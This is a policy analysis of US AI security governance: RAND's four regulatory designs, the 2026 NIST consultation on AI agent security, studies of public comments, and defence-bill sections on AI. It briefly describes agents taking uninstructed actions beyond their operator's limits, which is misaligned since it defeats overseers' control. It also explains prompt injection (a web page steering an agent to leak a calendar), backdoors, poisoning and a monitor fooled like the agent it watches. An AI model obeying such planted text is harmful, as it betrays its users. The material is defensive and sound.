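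RAND also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Many questions were about which protections developers found hardest and what help the government could offer, with RAND's security levels as the reference point. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. The interviews are therefore better evidence about useful government help than about how developers would respond to a regulator.

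A bigger limitation is that there is little public data on how secure firms are under each regime. Mitch and colleagues say they could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security. Their cases can show how a regime failed, but they are much weaker evidence that any regime worked.

### How a regime breaks down

They conclude from the cases that a regime needs four elements: an institution with enough authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and enforcement. Every regime they studied had all four to some extent, so the evidence that each is needed comes from cases where one was weak.

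The electricity grid had standards long before anyone could enforce them. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability rules. Some companies did not fully follow the rules, and the body had no legal power to enforce them. It eventually asked Congress for that power and got it in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

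The report's best-supported lesson is that self-assessment is not enough, because two departments made the mistake of relying on it with very different firms. The health department at first relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and other organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found some without multifactor login, which RAND's scale requires even at SL1. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

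Outside checks can fail too. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used in the payment card industry found that some missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses could still get certificates.

The chemical industry's security regime ended when the temporary law behind it expired. It had required high-risk plants to write security plans that met 18 performance standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) approved the plans and inspected the plants. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the law, but the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul objected that the programme burdened business and duplicated other rules. Government auditors had found evidence of duplication, with overlapping requirements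 in six other federal programmes. CISA announced that about 3,300 facilities no longer had to follow the rules, in a statement quoted in *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the effects of the lapse three years later. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, the most serious loss was the screening of staff against the terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot do themselves and which had identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links. CISA's chemical security staff also fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The lapse can't fully explain that drop, because 96% of the posts were still filled in fiscal 2024, after the law had expired, and MeriTalk reports that CISA as a whole lost more than a quarter of its workforce during 2025.

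Mitch and colleagues mention the lapse only briefly. They don't say whether their own proposed AI law should expire, which seems an important omission given that one of their main models lapsed.

### Design 1: a federal regulator

The first design needs an act of Congress. It would turn CAISI into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute, under a five-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

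A developer would start by registering its model and estimating how many computing operations it used in training, which would determine the model's tier. Above 10²⁶ operations, the developer would write a plan for resisting foreign states, and the institute would review it, inspect the company and send government testers to try to break in. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶, the developer would need an annual audit and a plan for meeting baseline controls. Below 10²³, it would have to meet the same controls but could certify itself. This last rule fits poorly with the health and defence cases, though small models presumably pose less risk.

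Every covered developer would report serious security incidents within 72 hours and submit a risk report each quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially and would be protected against retaliation.

A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines, a public announcement or an order to stop training or deploying models. The illustrative fines start at $100,000 for problems like poor documentation. For systemic failures, they start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day.

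However, Mitch and colleagues would cap total fines at a share of annual revenue, suggesting 2%. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the cap would be $20 million. A critical violation would reach the cap after two days of extra penalties ($10 million + 2 × $5 million), and further delay would not increase the fine. The order to stop training is therefore the more serious threat to a company determined not to comply.

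### Design 2: authorisation for federal use

The second design doesn't need a new law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, would issue a memo, and a new clause in the purchasing regulations would put it into effect. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, would open an AI office to run the scheme.

That office would decide how sensitive the planned use was. The developer would then hire an accredited outside auditor and submit a security plan. If satisfied, the office would authorise the developer for a set period, such as two years, provided the developer kept scanning for flaws, reported incidents and went through further audits. A developer that fell short would have to fix the problem or lose its authorisation, but would not pay a fine.

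The lowest tier would correspond to SL1 to SL3, the middle tier to SL4, and the highest, for secret data, to SL5. This is odd because the compulsory first design aims only for SL3 and SL4. The top tier would also require a level that RAND said in 2024 nobody could yet achieve.

Mitch and colleagues wanted the memo to supplement a 2022 policy that required software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. OMB withdrew that policy on 23 January 2026, criticising its processes as "unproven and burdensome" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) made each agency head responsible for the security of the products on the agency's network. OMB could still write a new memo for AI developers, but that would reverse its current approach.

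### Design 3: an industry certificate

In the third design, AI companies would set up their own standards organisation. Its only legal basis would be the members' agreement. Joining would be voluntary, but members would accept the organisation's rules and rulings. Government officials could sit on its committees but not vote.

A developer would register its model, assess itself and then undergo an independent audit. A committee would decide whether to certify the developer and would publish the result, and a separate panel would hear disputes. Certified developers would have to report incidents and be reassessed periodically. The penalties would be publicity, suspension and loss of the certificate.

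Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They argue that even the industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards depend on government-authorised powers that the AI industry lacks. A certificate might still matter if customers or insurers demanded it, but the design does not rely on such demand.

### Design 4: self-regulation with government help

The last design has no compulsory steps, audits or penalties. Developers would choose their own protections, and the government would help by developing standards with them, sharing intelligence about attackers, testing their defences and vetting staff in sensitive jobs.

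Some of this help would be hard to buy elsewhere. CISA's testers once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's systems, while commercial tests typically last two or three. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge of how foreign states operate. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found gaps in several areas, including limits on outgoing data and vetting of investors.

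The White House had already proposed some of these ideas, including a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Their report was published in October, so the White House cannot have taken the ideas from it.

The government has less help to offer than it did when Mitch and colleagues did their research. CISA's staff cuts affect its testers too. Companies that share threat information rely on a 2015 law that protects them from liability, and Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to make clear that the law covers AI developers. In November 2026, a stopgap measure was keeping those protections in force until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

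As for self-regulation, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies on the risks of their most advanced models. Publishing a policy does not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promised measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in certain dangerous areas. That developer would both judge the evidence and pay for the measures.

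### What the ratings rest on

Mitch and colleagues rated each design on three questions. In the last column, "low" means a heavy burden.

| Design | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Minimises burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
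| Self-regulation with help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the team's judgements. They rest mostly on how strict each design could be, how many developers it would cover and how much pressure it could put on them, and only loosely on the case studies, which could not measure security. The regulator gets "high" for security because Mitch and colleagues expect it to set the strictest requirements, including protection against foreign states, and to have the authority to enforce them. That is hard to reconcile with their tiers, since the top tier for federal suppliers has a more demanding technical target. The regulator's "high" for compliance rests on its legal powers and its coverage of every high-risk developer. The burden of the industry certificate is also uncertain, because it is rated "high" above but moderate in a more detailed table in the same report.

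None of the three columns rates how likely a design is to be adopted. This matters because a regulator can't improve security if Congress never creates it, and one with a small budget could end up like the health department, whose investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Other RAND researchers, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), looked at feasibility more directly in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They asked 24 experts to evaluate 11 kinds of measures over three rounds and found limited optimism. Their study covered a wider set of harms than poor security, so its results can't simply be added to the table, but a similar exercise would have made these ratings more informative.

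### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

The lesson about self-assessment probably applies regardless of how fast the technology changes, because a company that assesses its own security has a reason to be lenient.

Detailed requirements, however, can go out of date. Auditors found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. AI security rules that old would predate large language models. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, also from RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) find that AI is already moving faster than policy and regulation, and look to businesses and civil society to fill some of the gaps.

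Mitch and colleagues propose specifying results where possible. A rule might require a developer to stop foreign states from stealing its weights, and leave the method to the developer. Such a rule should last longer than a list of approved products, but someone still has to judge whether the chosen method is good enough, and they concede that the government may lack the expertise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests first requiring developers to tell the government what protections they have in place, then tightening the rules as models become more capable. This would give regulators time to learn, but protection would be weaker early on.

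AI should be easier to oversee than the older industries in one respect, because only a small number of companies build frontier models, while health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations. GAO's *Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed* (2026) reports that the agency that oversees contractors with classified information carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 with about 470 staff and $160 million. An AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer several times a year with a fraction of that staff and budget, if it could hire the right people.

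Giving firms time to correct their mistakes carries over poorly to AI security, because nobody can recall stolen weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card. A thief with a fast connection could copy a large model in under half an hour, so thirty days is a long time to leave a critical weakness open. None of the four designs explicitly makes a developer wait for approval before it trains a model, whereas nuclear operators need a licence before they can run a reactor.

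### Can a purchasing condition bind a developer that doesn't need government customers?

Mitch and colleagues say that federal contracts can't force developers to adopt security standards. A company that finds the terms too demanding can turn down federal work, as some firms do with classified contracts. That option also limits how strict the terms can be, because the government wants access to the best models.

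The condition could still protect more than government data. If a developer sells agencies the same model it sells everyone else, it has one set of weights to secure, and all its customers benefit. Mitch and colleagues found that agencies could get several leading models through approved cloud services even though the developers had not applied the full set of federal controls to the systems where they built the models. The condition would close that gap. But a developer could avoid much of the cost by offering the government an older model or by applying only for the lowest tier.

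The government also has to be prepared to go without models that aren't authorised. When FedRAMP was slow to approve cloud services, some agencies used unapproved ones. An agency that badly wants a particular model will be tempted to do the same, especially if no authorised competitor is nearly as good.

The "medium" rating for security therefore assumes that most leading developers want federal business and will submit their best models. The scheme doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research, because nobody is buying it.

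## Public comments and the 2026 US consultation on AI agent security

Under each of RAND's four designs, someone has to write detailed security requirements. Federal agencies usually invite comments from anyone before they write such requirements. Submitting a comment is one of the easiest forms of advocacy because it doesn't require personal access to officials.

### How a US consultation works

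The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice explains what the agency plans to do or wants to know, sets a deadline for comments and gives the number of a docket, which is a public file on regulations.gov. The agency posts the comments there, so rivals, journalists and researchers can read them.

An agency's duty to commenters depends on the kind of notice. To make a binding rule, it generally has to publish a draft and, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, consider the comments before it issues the final version. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must also respond to significant comments, which are roughly those that raise a point that could change the decision. If the agency ignores one, an opponent of the rule can ask a court to strike it down, which gives commenters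 some leverage even over officials who dislike their views.

An agency issues a request for information before it has a draft. It doesn't have to answer the replies or publish a document afterwards. Draft guidance, such as NIST's SP 800-239 on data centres, gives commenters a text to criticise, but the agency doesn't have to respond because the guidance isn't binding. An agency can still choose to reply, as the British government did after consulting on its code for AI cyber security.

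NIST also has considerable freedom in how it collects views on voluntary documents. Its Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST discussed the profile at a workshop in 2025, published a preliminary draft that December and took written comments until 30 January 2026. For its AI control overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses of AI, it published a concept paper in August 2025 and opened a Slack channel where people could discuss the work with the drafters. The channel suits engineers who want to argue over a detail, but it leaves less of a public record than a docket, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whose suggestion changed the text.

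### The request on AI agents

On 8 January 2026, CAISI opened a consultation on AI agents with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request defined an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that gives the model tools to act with. CAISI asked for comments only on systems that can change something outside themselves, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

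CAISI asked about risks that come from the model inside the agent. An attacker might feed the model hostile data during training or while it works. Someone might have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. A model that nobody has tampered with might also cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective. Respondents had until 9 March to answer 24 questions on threats, defences, testing, limits on what agents can access, and the government's role. CAISI marked nine as priorities for people short of time.

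NIST promised to consider every relevant comment but said only that responses "may inform" its work. In its announcement, NIST said it would use the input for voluntary guidelines.

The consultation's scope shaped what advocates could usefully say. CAISI did not want comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks, a major concern for many who worry about advanced AI. It asked which disclosures might create new weaknesses if the government made them mandatory, but did not directly ask whether any should be mandatory.

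In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted over 80 substantive comments. NIST probably received several hundred submissions, since Amazon's is number 532 in the docket. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Trade associations mostly wanted the result to be voluntary and flexible.

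Some commenters had a product to promote. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that everyone else will have to build around whichever design NIST picks. They expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers to use it too, so a firm may have little choice about following it. They still doubt that one company could capture the whole framework, because the commenters work on different parts of the technology and want different things. That argument is weaker for a single component, such as agent identity.

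### Four answers on prompt injection

Commenters named indirect prompt injection more consistently than any other threat. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with hidden instructions for a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the contents to the attacker. The paper was written on behalf of Perplexity, an AI company whose agents have millions of users.

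They trace the problem to how language models take in text. Ordinary secure software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as one sequence. Developers mark which parts come from the operator, the user or an outside source, and train the model to give some parts priority, but nothing in the model's design enforces that priority.

The other three submissions came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on large-scale risks from advanced AI; and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. All three named prompt injection as a threat, and none proposed relying on the model alone to resist it.

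CCIA (2026) gave the model the largest role in defending against attacks. Developers can generate thousands of artificial attacks and train the agent to ignore them. CCIA also proposed filtering inputs and outputs, giving each agent only the permissions its job requires, and having a person approve consequential actions such as transferring money. It did not want people to approve routine steps, because that would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

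Li and colleagues were more doubtful about filters, because attacks are rare compared with harmless text. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reads a million web pages, 100 of which contain an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the agent discards every flagged page, it loses a lot of useful material, and if it asks the user each time, the user will soon start clicking "yes" without reading.

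They therefore want at least one layer of ordinary code outside the model, such as a list of permitted tools or a cap on the number of payments. This code blocks forbidden actions whatever the model decides. They also describe CaMeL, a research design that uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted emails and web pages, but what it finds there can't alter the plan. Someone still has to define the legitimate steps in advance, and nobody has worked out how to do that for open-ended requests.

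FLI's submission, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), also asks for fixed controls outside the model, but puts them first and treats AI-based defences as a supplement. Mallah argues that an AI supervisor may fall for the same tricks as the agent it watches, whereas a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". The submission proposes that permissions expire unless someone renews them, and that agents need a person's approval to create more agents than their operator has authorised.

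FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate. FDD argues that most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent authority it should never have had. It advises deciding which outcomes are unacceptable, tracing how an agent could cause them, and designing the system to remove those routes.

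The technical differences between these four are fairly small. They disagree much more about what the government should require. CCIA wanted the government to specify outcomes and leave the methods to industry, with new laws only where existing ones had a demonstrable gap. Perplexity asked NIST for a reference design that companies could use as a checklist. Such a checklist would probably add little work for Perplexity, since it says the fixed controls it favours are already common in commercial agents.

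FDD wanted mandatory rules for the government's own systems and suppliers. Federal penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system, would have to include prompt injection, and agencies would repeat the tests after any significant change to a model. FDD also urged NIST to speed up work on the control overlays for agents, which were still in development while agencies were already deploying agents.

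Mallah went furthest, asking for mandatory incident reports from developers or deployers above a certain scale or capability, and arguing that organisations have good reasons to keep quiet about their failures. Mallah also wanted minimum security terms in federal contracts and official confirmation that existing law makes companies liable for harm their agents cause.

### What NIST has published since

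*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in May 2026, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security are holding back their adoption. Commenters also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

This was more than NIST had to do. However, NIST summarised the comments rather than accepting some requests and explaining why it rejected others. The abstract lists three roles that commenters saw for government: giving guidance on implementation, helping to share information, and promoting standards. All three suit the voluntary approach that trade associations wanted, and mandatory reporting is absent. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because NIST is not a regulator and cannot order companies to report incidents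 or decide who is liable. FLI was partly asking the wrong agency, although legislators can now read its submission in the public record.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access it legitimately has. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. This definition covers the case the two companies had described. But the January request had already raised the possibility that a model could pursue the wrong objective without being tampered with, so the officials may have been moving toward such a definition anyway.

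The October document also recommends notifying the government of such incidents, a voluntary version of what FLI asked for. Its definition of these incidents excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it doesn't cover an agent hijacked by prompt injection.

NIST has dealt with some of the commenters' other concerns separately. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. On 9 November, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the damage. CAISI listed an earlier edition among the resources in its January request, and the new edition concentrates on agents.

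In its announcement of the draft, NIST (2026) credits a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, but does not mention the consultation. Hamin also co-wrote the summary of the responses, so the comments may well have influenced the draft, but neither the announcement nor the summary shows that they did.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

One agency's docket is limited evidence about commenters in general. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 dockets on AI from ten federal agencies. They asked whether companies use comments to swamp regulators with technical information that others cannot match, a form of regulatory capture.

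The researchers started with 208 Federal Register search results and kept those that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The 40 dockets they kept held 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, then removed mass-campaign duplicates and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments. The findings therefore describe long, organised submissions rather than comments from typical members of the public.

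To find the citations, the researchers marked up about a hundred comments by hand, then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract citations from the whole collection. On the hand-marked comments, the model found 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and 82% of the sentences it picked out did contain one. It was less reliable at identifying authors' affiliations. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules, a second AI model, and manual coding for the hardest cases.

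In the team's statistical model, a comment twice as long as another is expected to contain about 2.4 times as many citations. The team therefore compared commenters at equal comment length. It also adjusted for differences between dockets in how much comments cite, and for organisations that commented many times.

| Commenter | Citations at equal length (business = 1) | Share of cited research that is the commenter's own |
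|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 40.3% |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 13.7% |
| Government body | 2.15 | 15.6% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.6% |
| Business | 1.00 | 15.6% |
| Individual | 0.62 | Not given |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a civil society comment of the same length had about nine. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests companies leave some of the legal argument to their trade associations.

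Of all citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints, papers that had not been peer-reviewed when the commenter cited them. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Preprints are normal in AI research, where a peer-reviewed version may appear long after the finding has stopped being new.

Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. In the agent docket, CCIA cited its own earlier filings and research in at least six footnotes, Perplexity cited its own studies of agent security, and FLI cited work by its president's research group.

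Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that business uses comments alone to overwhelm regulators with evidence. Their counts support that conclusion, at least for cited evidence. Their data do not establish their further claim that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options while businesses advocate for a position, because they did not examine how commenters used their sources. A group can cite many papers that all support the policy it already wanted. The researchers also write that business commenters refer to their own research most often, but in their figures universities do so far more. Businesses do stand out in their use of preprints, which make up 64% of their citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities.

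Counting citations also misses some valuable evidence. CAISI asked for examples and case studies from people who had built or used agents. A company that describes an attack on its own product may give officials unpublished information, but its description would count as no evidence under this method.

Most importantly, the study measures what commenters submitted, not what officials did with it. Tran and colleagues say they could not test influence because many of the consultations had not produced a regulation. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press, so a company with good access may not need to put much effort into a public comment.

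### Do comments change rules?

Researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly in other fields, and Tran and colleagues review the results. Early studies found little sign that business had an unfair advantage. Later work with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found at most weak links between the two.

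The quality of public comments seems to matter more than their number. A 2022 study by Steven Balla and colleagues found that mass comment campaigns had little measurable influence. In a 2024 survey, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The survey is encouraging for a small group with one good engineer, although officials would be expected to say they value such comments.

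Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 is the most useful of these studies for judging advocates' claims. Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect themselves in court, because an agency that has visibly responded to an objection is harder to sue for ignoring it.

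A citation in a final rule is therefore much weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because it may only show that the agency took the commenter seriously as a possible opponent. Even in the remaining third, the agency might have changed the text for another reason. To show influence, an advocate needs to point to a specific change between the draft and the final version, and preferably to an agency explanation linking it to the comment.

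Nobody can compare a draft with a final version for the agent consultation, because CAISI had no draft in January. Officials may be most open to new ideas when they issue a request for information, but influence at that stage is also the hardest to trace. It should be easier to trace in NIST's draft on attacks. Comments close on 18 December 2026, and once NIST publishes the final version, anyone will be able to compare it with the draft and any comments NIST makes public.

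## Security conditions in US government purchasing

FDD and the Future of Life Institute, two of the groups that answered NIST's questions about AI agents, wanted the government to impose security requirements on its suppliers. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to do this in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Pentagon must write security rules for the AI it buys and include them in its contracts.

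Congress sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Because members treat it as a must-pass bill, they add measures that would struggle to pass alone. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the NDAA. The 2026 act is 1,259 pages long, and GovWin IQ, in *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), counts nearly three times as many AI measures in it as in the previous year's act.

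### What Section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA covers AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and the components used to make them. Those components include source code, model weights, training data and details of the methods used to develop the system, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). On a plain reading, the section covers a developer's research methods and training data even if the Pentagon never receives them.

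The Pentagon's framework has to address dishonest staff, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Protection must be proportional to the damage that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal term for computers the government uses for intelligence, military command and related work.

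This resembles RAND's method of matching defences to attackers, and the relevant paragraph is headed "Security levels". However, RAND described the attackers each level should stop, while Congress referred to an existing class of government computers. The Pentagon has to work out what similar protection would mean for a company whose model also serves millions of ordinary customers.

Congress also gave companies some grounds for resisting strict rules. The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment. Where feasible, it must also write the extra requirements to cover all its software, with provisions specific to highly capable AI only where it sees a need. The act does not define how much delay is too much, so a developer could cite delay as an objection to almost any demanding measure.

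### From the statute to a supplier's contract

Section 1513 puts no direct duty on any company. The Pentagon first has to write the framework, and it must seek to involve industry and academia. The framework must draw on NIST's Special Publication 800 series as far as feasible. That series includes SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the SL5 draft, and SP 800-239, the draft guidance on AI data centres. This is one way NIST's voluntary guidance could become a contract term.

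The Pentagon must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its addition to the general federal purchasing rules, or take "other similar action". Contracting officers would put the resulting clause into individual contracts. The Pentagon normally seeks public comment on DFARS amendments, which gives companies and advocates another chance to influence the details.

Someone also has to check whether suppliers comply. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build, where feasible, on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security. CMMC requires a self-assessment, an assessment by an accredited outside firm or one by the government, depending on how sensitive the contractor's data is. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's client alert, treats the inclusion of AI in CMMC as settled. The statute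 is less definite, because it doesn't name an assessor and could let AI suppliers assess themselves.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would need considerable changes to cover the security of AI model weights. It checks how contractors protect certain kinds of regulated government data. The weights of a commercial model belong to its developer and may sit in a data centre that holds no government data. An assessor who knows how to inspect a contractor's email and file servers may be unable to judge whether a developer's training cluster can resist a foreign intelligence service.

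Suppose one company trains a model, a second hosts it in the cloud, and a third builds it into a tool for planning military supplies. Section 1513 calls for requirements tailored to each company's task. The developer would mainly have to protect the weights and training data, the cloud company its servers and buildings, and the toolmaker the connections between the model and military data.

But the section covers only companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. If the toolmaker buys access to the model like any other customer, the developer may have no such agreement. The Pentagon would then have to require the toolmaker to pass the security terms on to the developer. Defence contracts often include such requirements, though a developer with many other customers could refuse the terms.

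The process could also take years. CMMC began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020 and became final in autumn 2025, nearly six years later. Crowell & Moring note that many contractors were still unprepared. If the AI requirements took as long, they would arrive in late 2031. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule.

Crowell & Moring nevertheless expect a significant effect on the wider market, because the Pentagon buys so much that its terms may become the industry's standard. Such an effect is plausible for developers that protect all their weights the same way, but less likely for a company that can set up a separate, better-protected version of its model for military use. The definition of covered components leaves some room to argue over what counts as part of that version.

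### How it differs from Sections 1512 and 1533

Two other sections of the same act deal with the security of the Pentagon's AI. Both are mainly instructions to the department about its own conduct.

| Section | What the Pentagon must produce | Dates set by the act |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, and a review of current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
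| 1513 | A security framework, then requirements for suppliers | Progress update by 16 June 2026, no deadline for the framework or the requirements |
| 1533 | A common method for assessing AI models | Team in place by 1 June 2026, method ready by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |

Section 1512 is the more technical of the two. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when a user loads the model. The review must also cover AI software that staff use without authorisation.

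Counterfeit parts and data poisoning appear in Section 1513 of the statute, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists them under Section 1512. The difference matters to suppliers because only Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to put the section's requirements into their contracts.

Section 1533 deals with whether a model is good enough for its intended use, which includes its security. A team drawn from across the Pentagon must set standards for performance, testing, documentation and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team's method for assessing models must also include FedRAMP's requirements for cloud services.

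The Pentagon must assess "major" AI systems, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found a weakness in how the term is defined. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it isn't used purely for research and testing. The Pentagon might therefore not have to assess a powerful model that a few dozen planners use for targeting, though it would have to assess a popular tool for drafting memos. Basumallik and colleagues, who write for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess the systems left out.

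### Have officials met the deadlines?

Several of these deadlines have passed, but the act does not require the Pentagon to show the public that it met them. The progress update on Section 1513 and the report under Section 1512 go to congressional committees. The Pentagon must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of creating the assessment team. A missed deadline could therefore go unnoticed outside Congress and the department.

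Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI. The department had until 1 April 2026 to establish it, but as of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could not tell from public material whether it had done so. They did not treat this as proof of failure, because the law required no announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a briefing on the committee. Pressure from one or two interested legislators may do more than a deadline to get a provision carried out.

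There is also some doubt about how much weight the Pentagon will give security. Hegseth's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to AI adoption. Basumallik and colleagues take this as a sign of how the department will strike the balance required by Section 1513, and they urge Congress to check that the department takes risks such as tampering seriously.

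Kraus is more optimistic about cybersecurity. He expects the Pentagon to resist some of the act's safety provisions but thinks it agrees with Congress on security, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely". The two readings are compatible, because officials can want secure AI and still put off a contract rule that would delay their purchases. Section 1513 lets them put it off indefinitely.

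### Did ARI make the difference?

ARI, Brad Carson's campaign group, published a list of five AI provisions it supported in the act and claimed a role in three of them. It said it "directly advocated for" Section 1513, "helped ensure" that Section 1533 "survived conference", and "helped shape" both chambers' versions of Section 1535.

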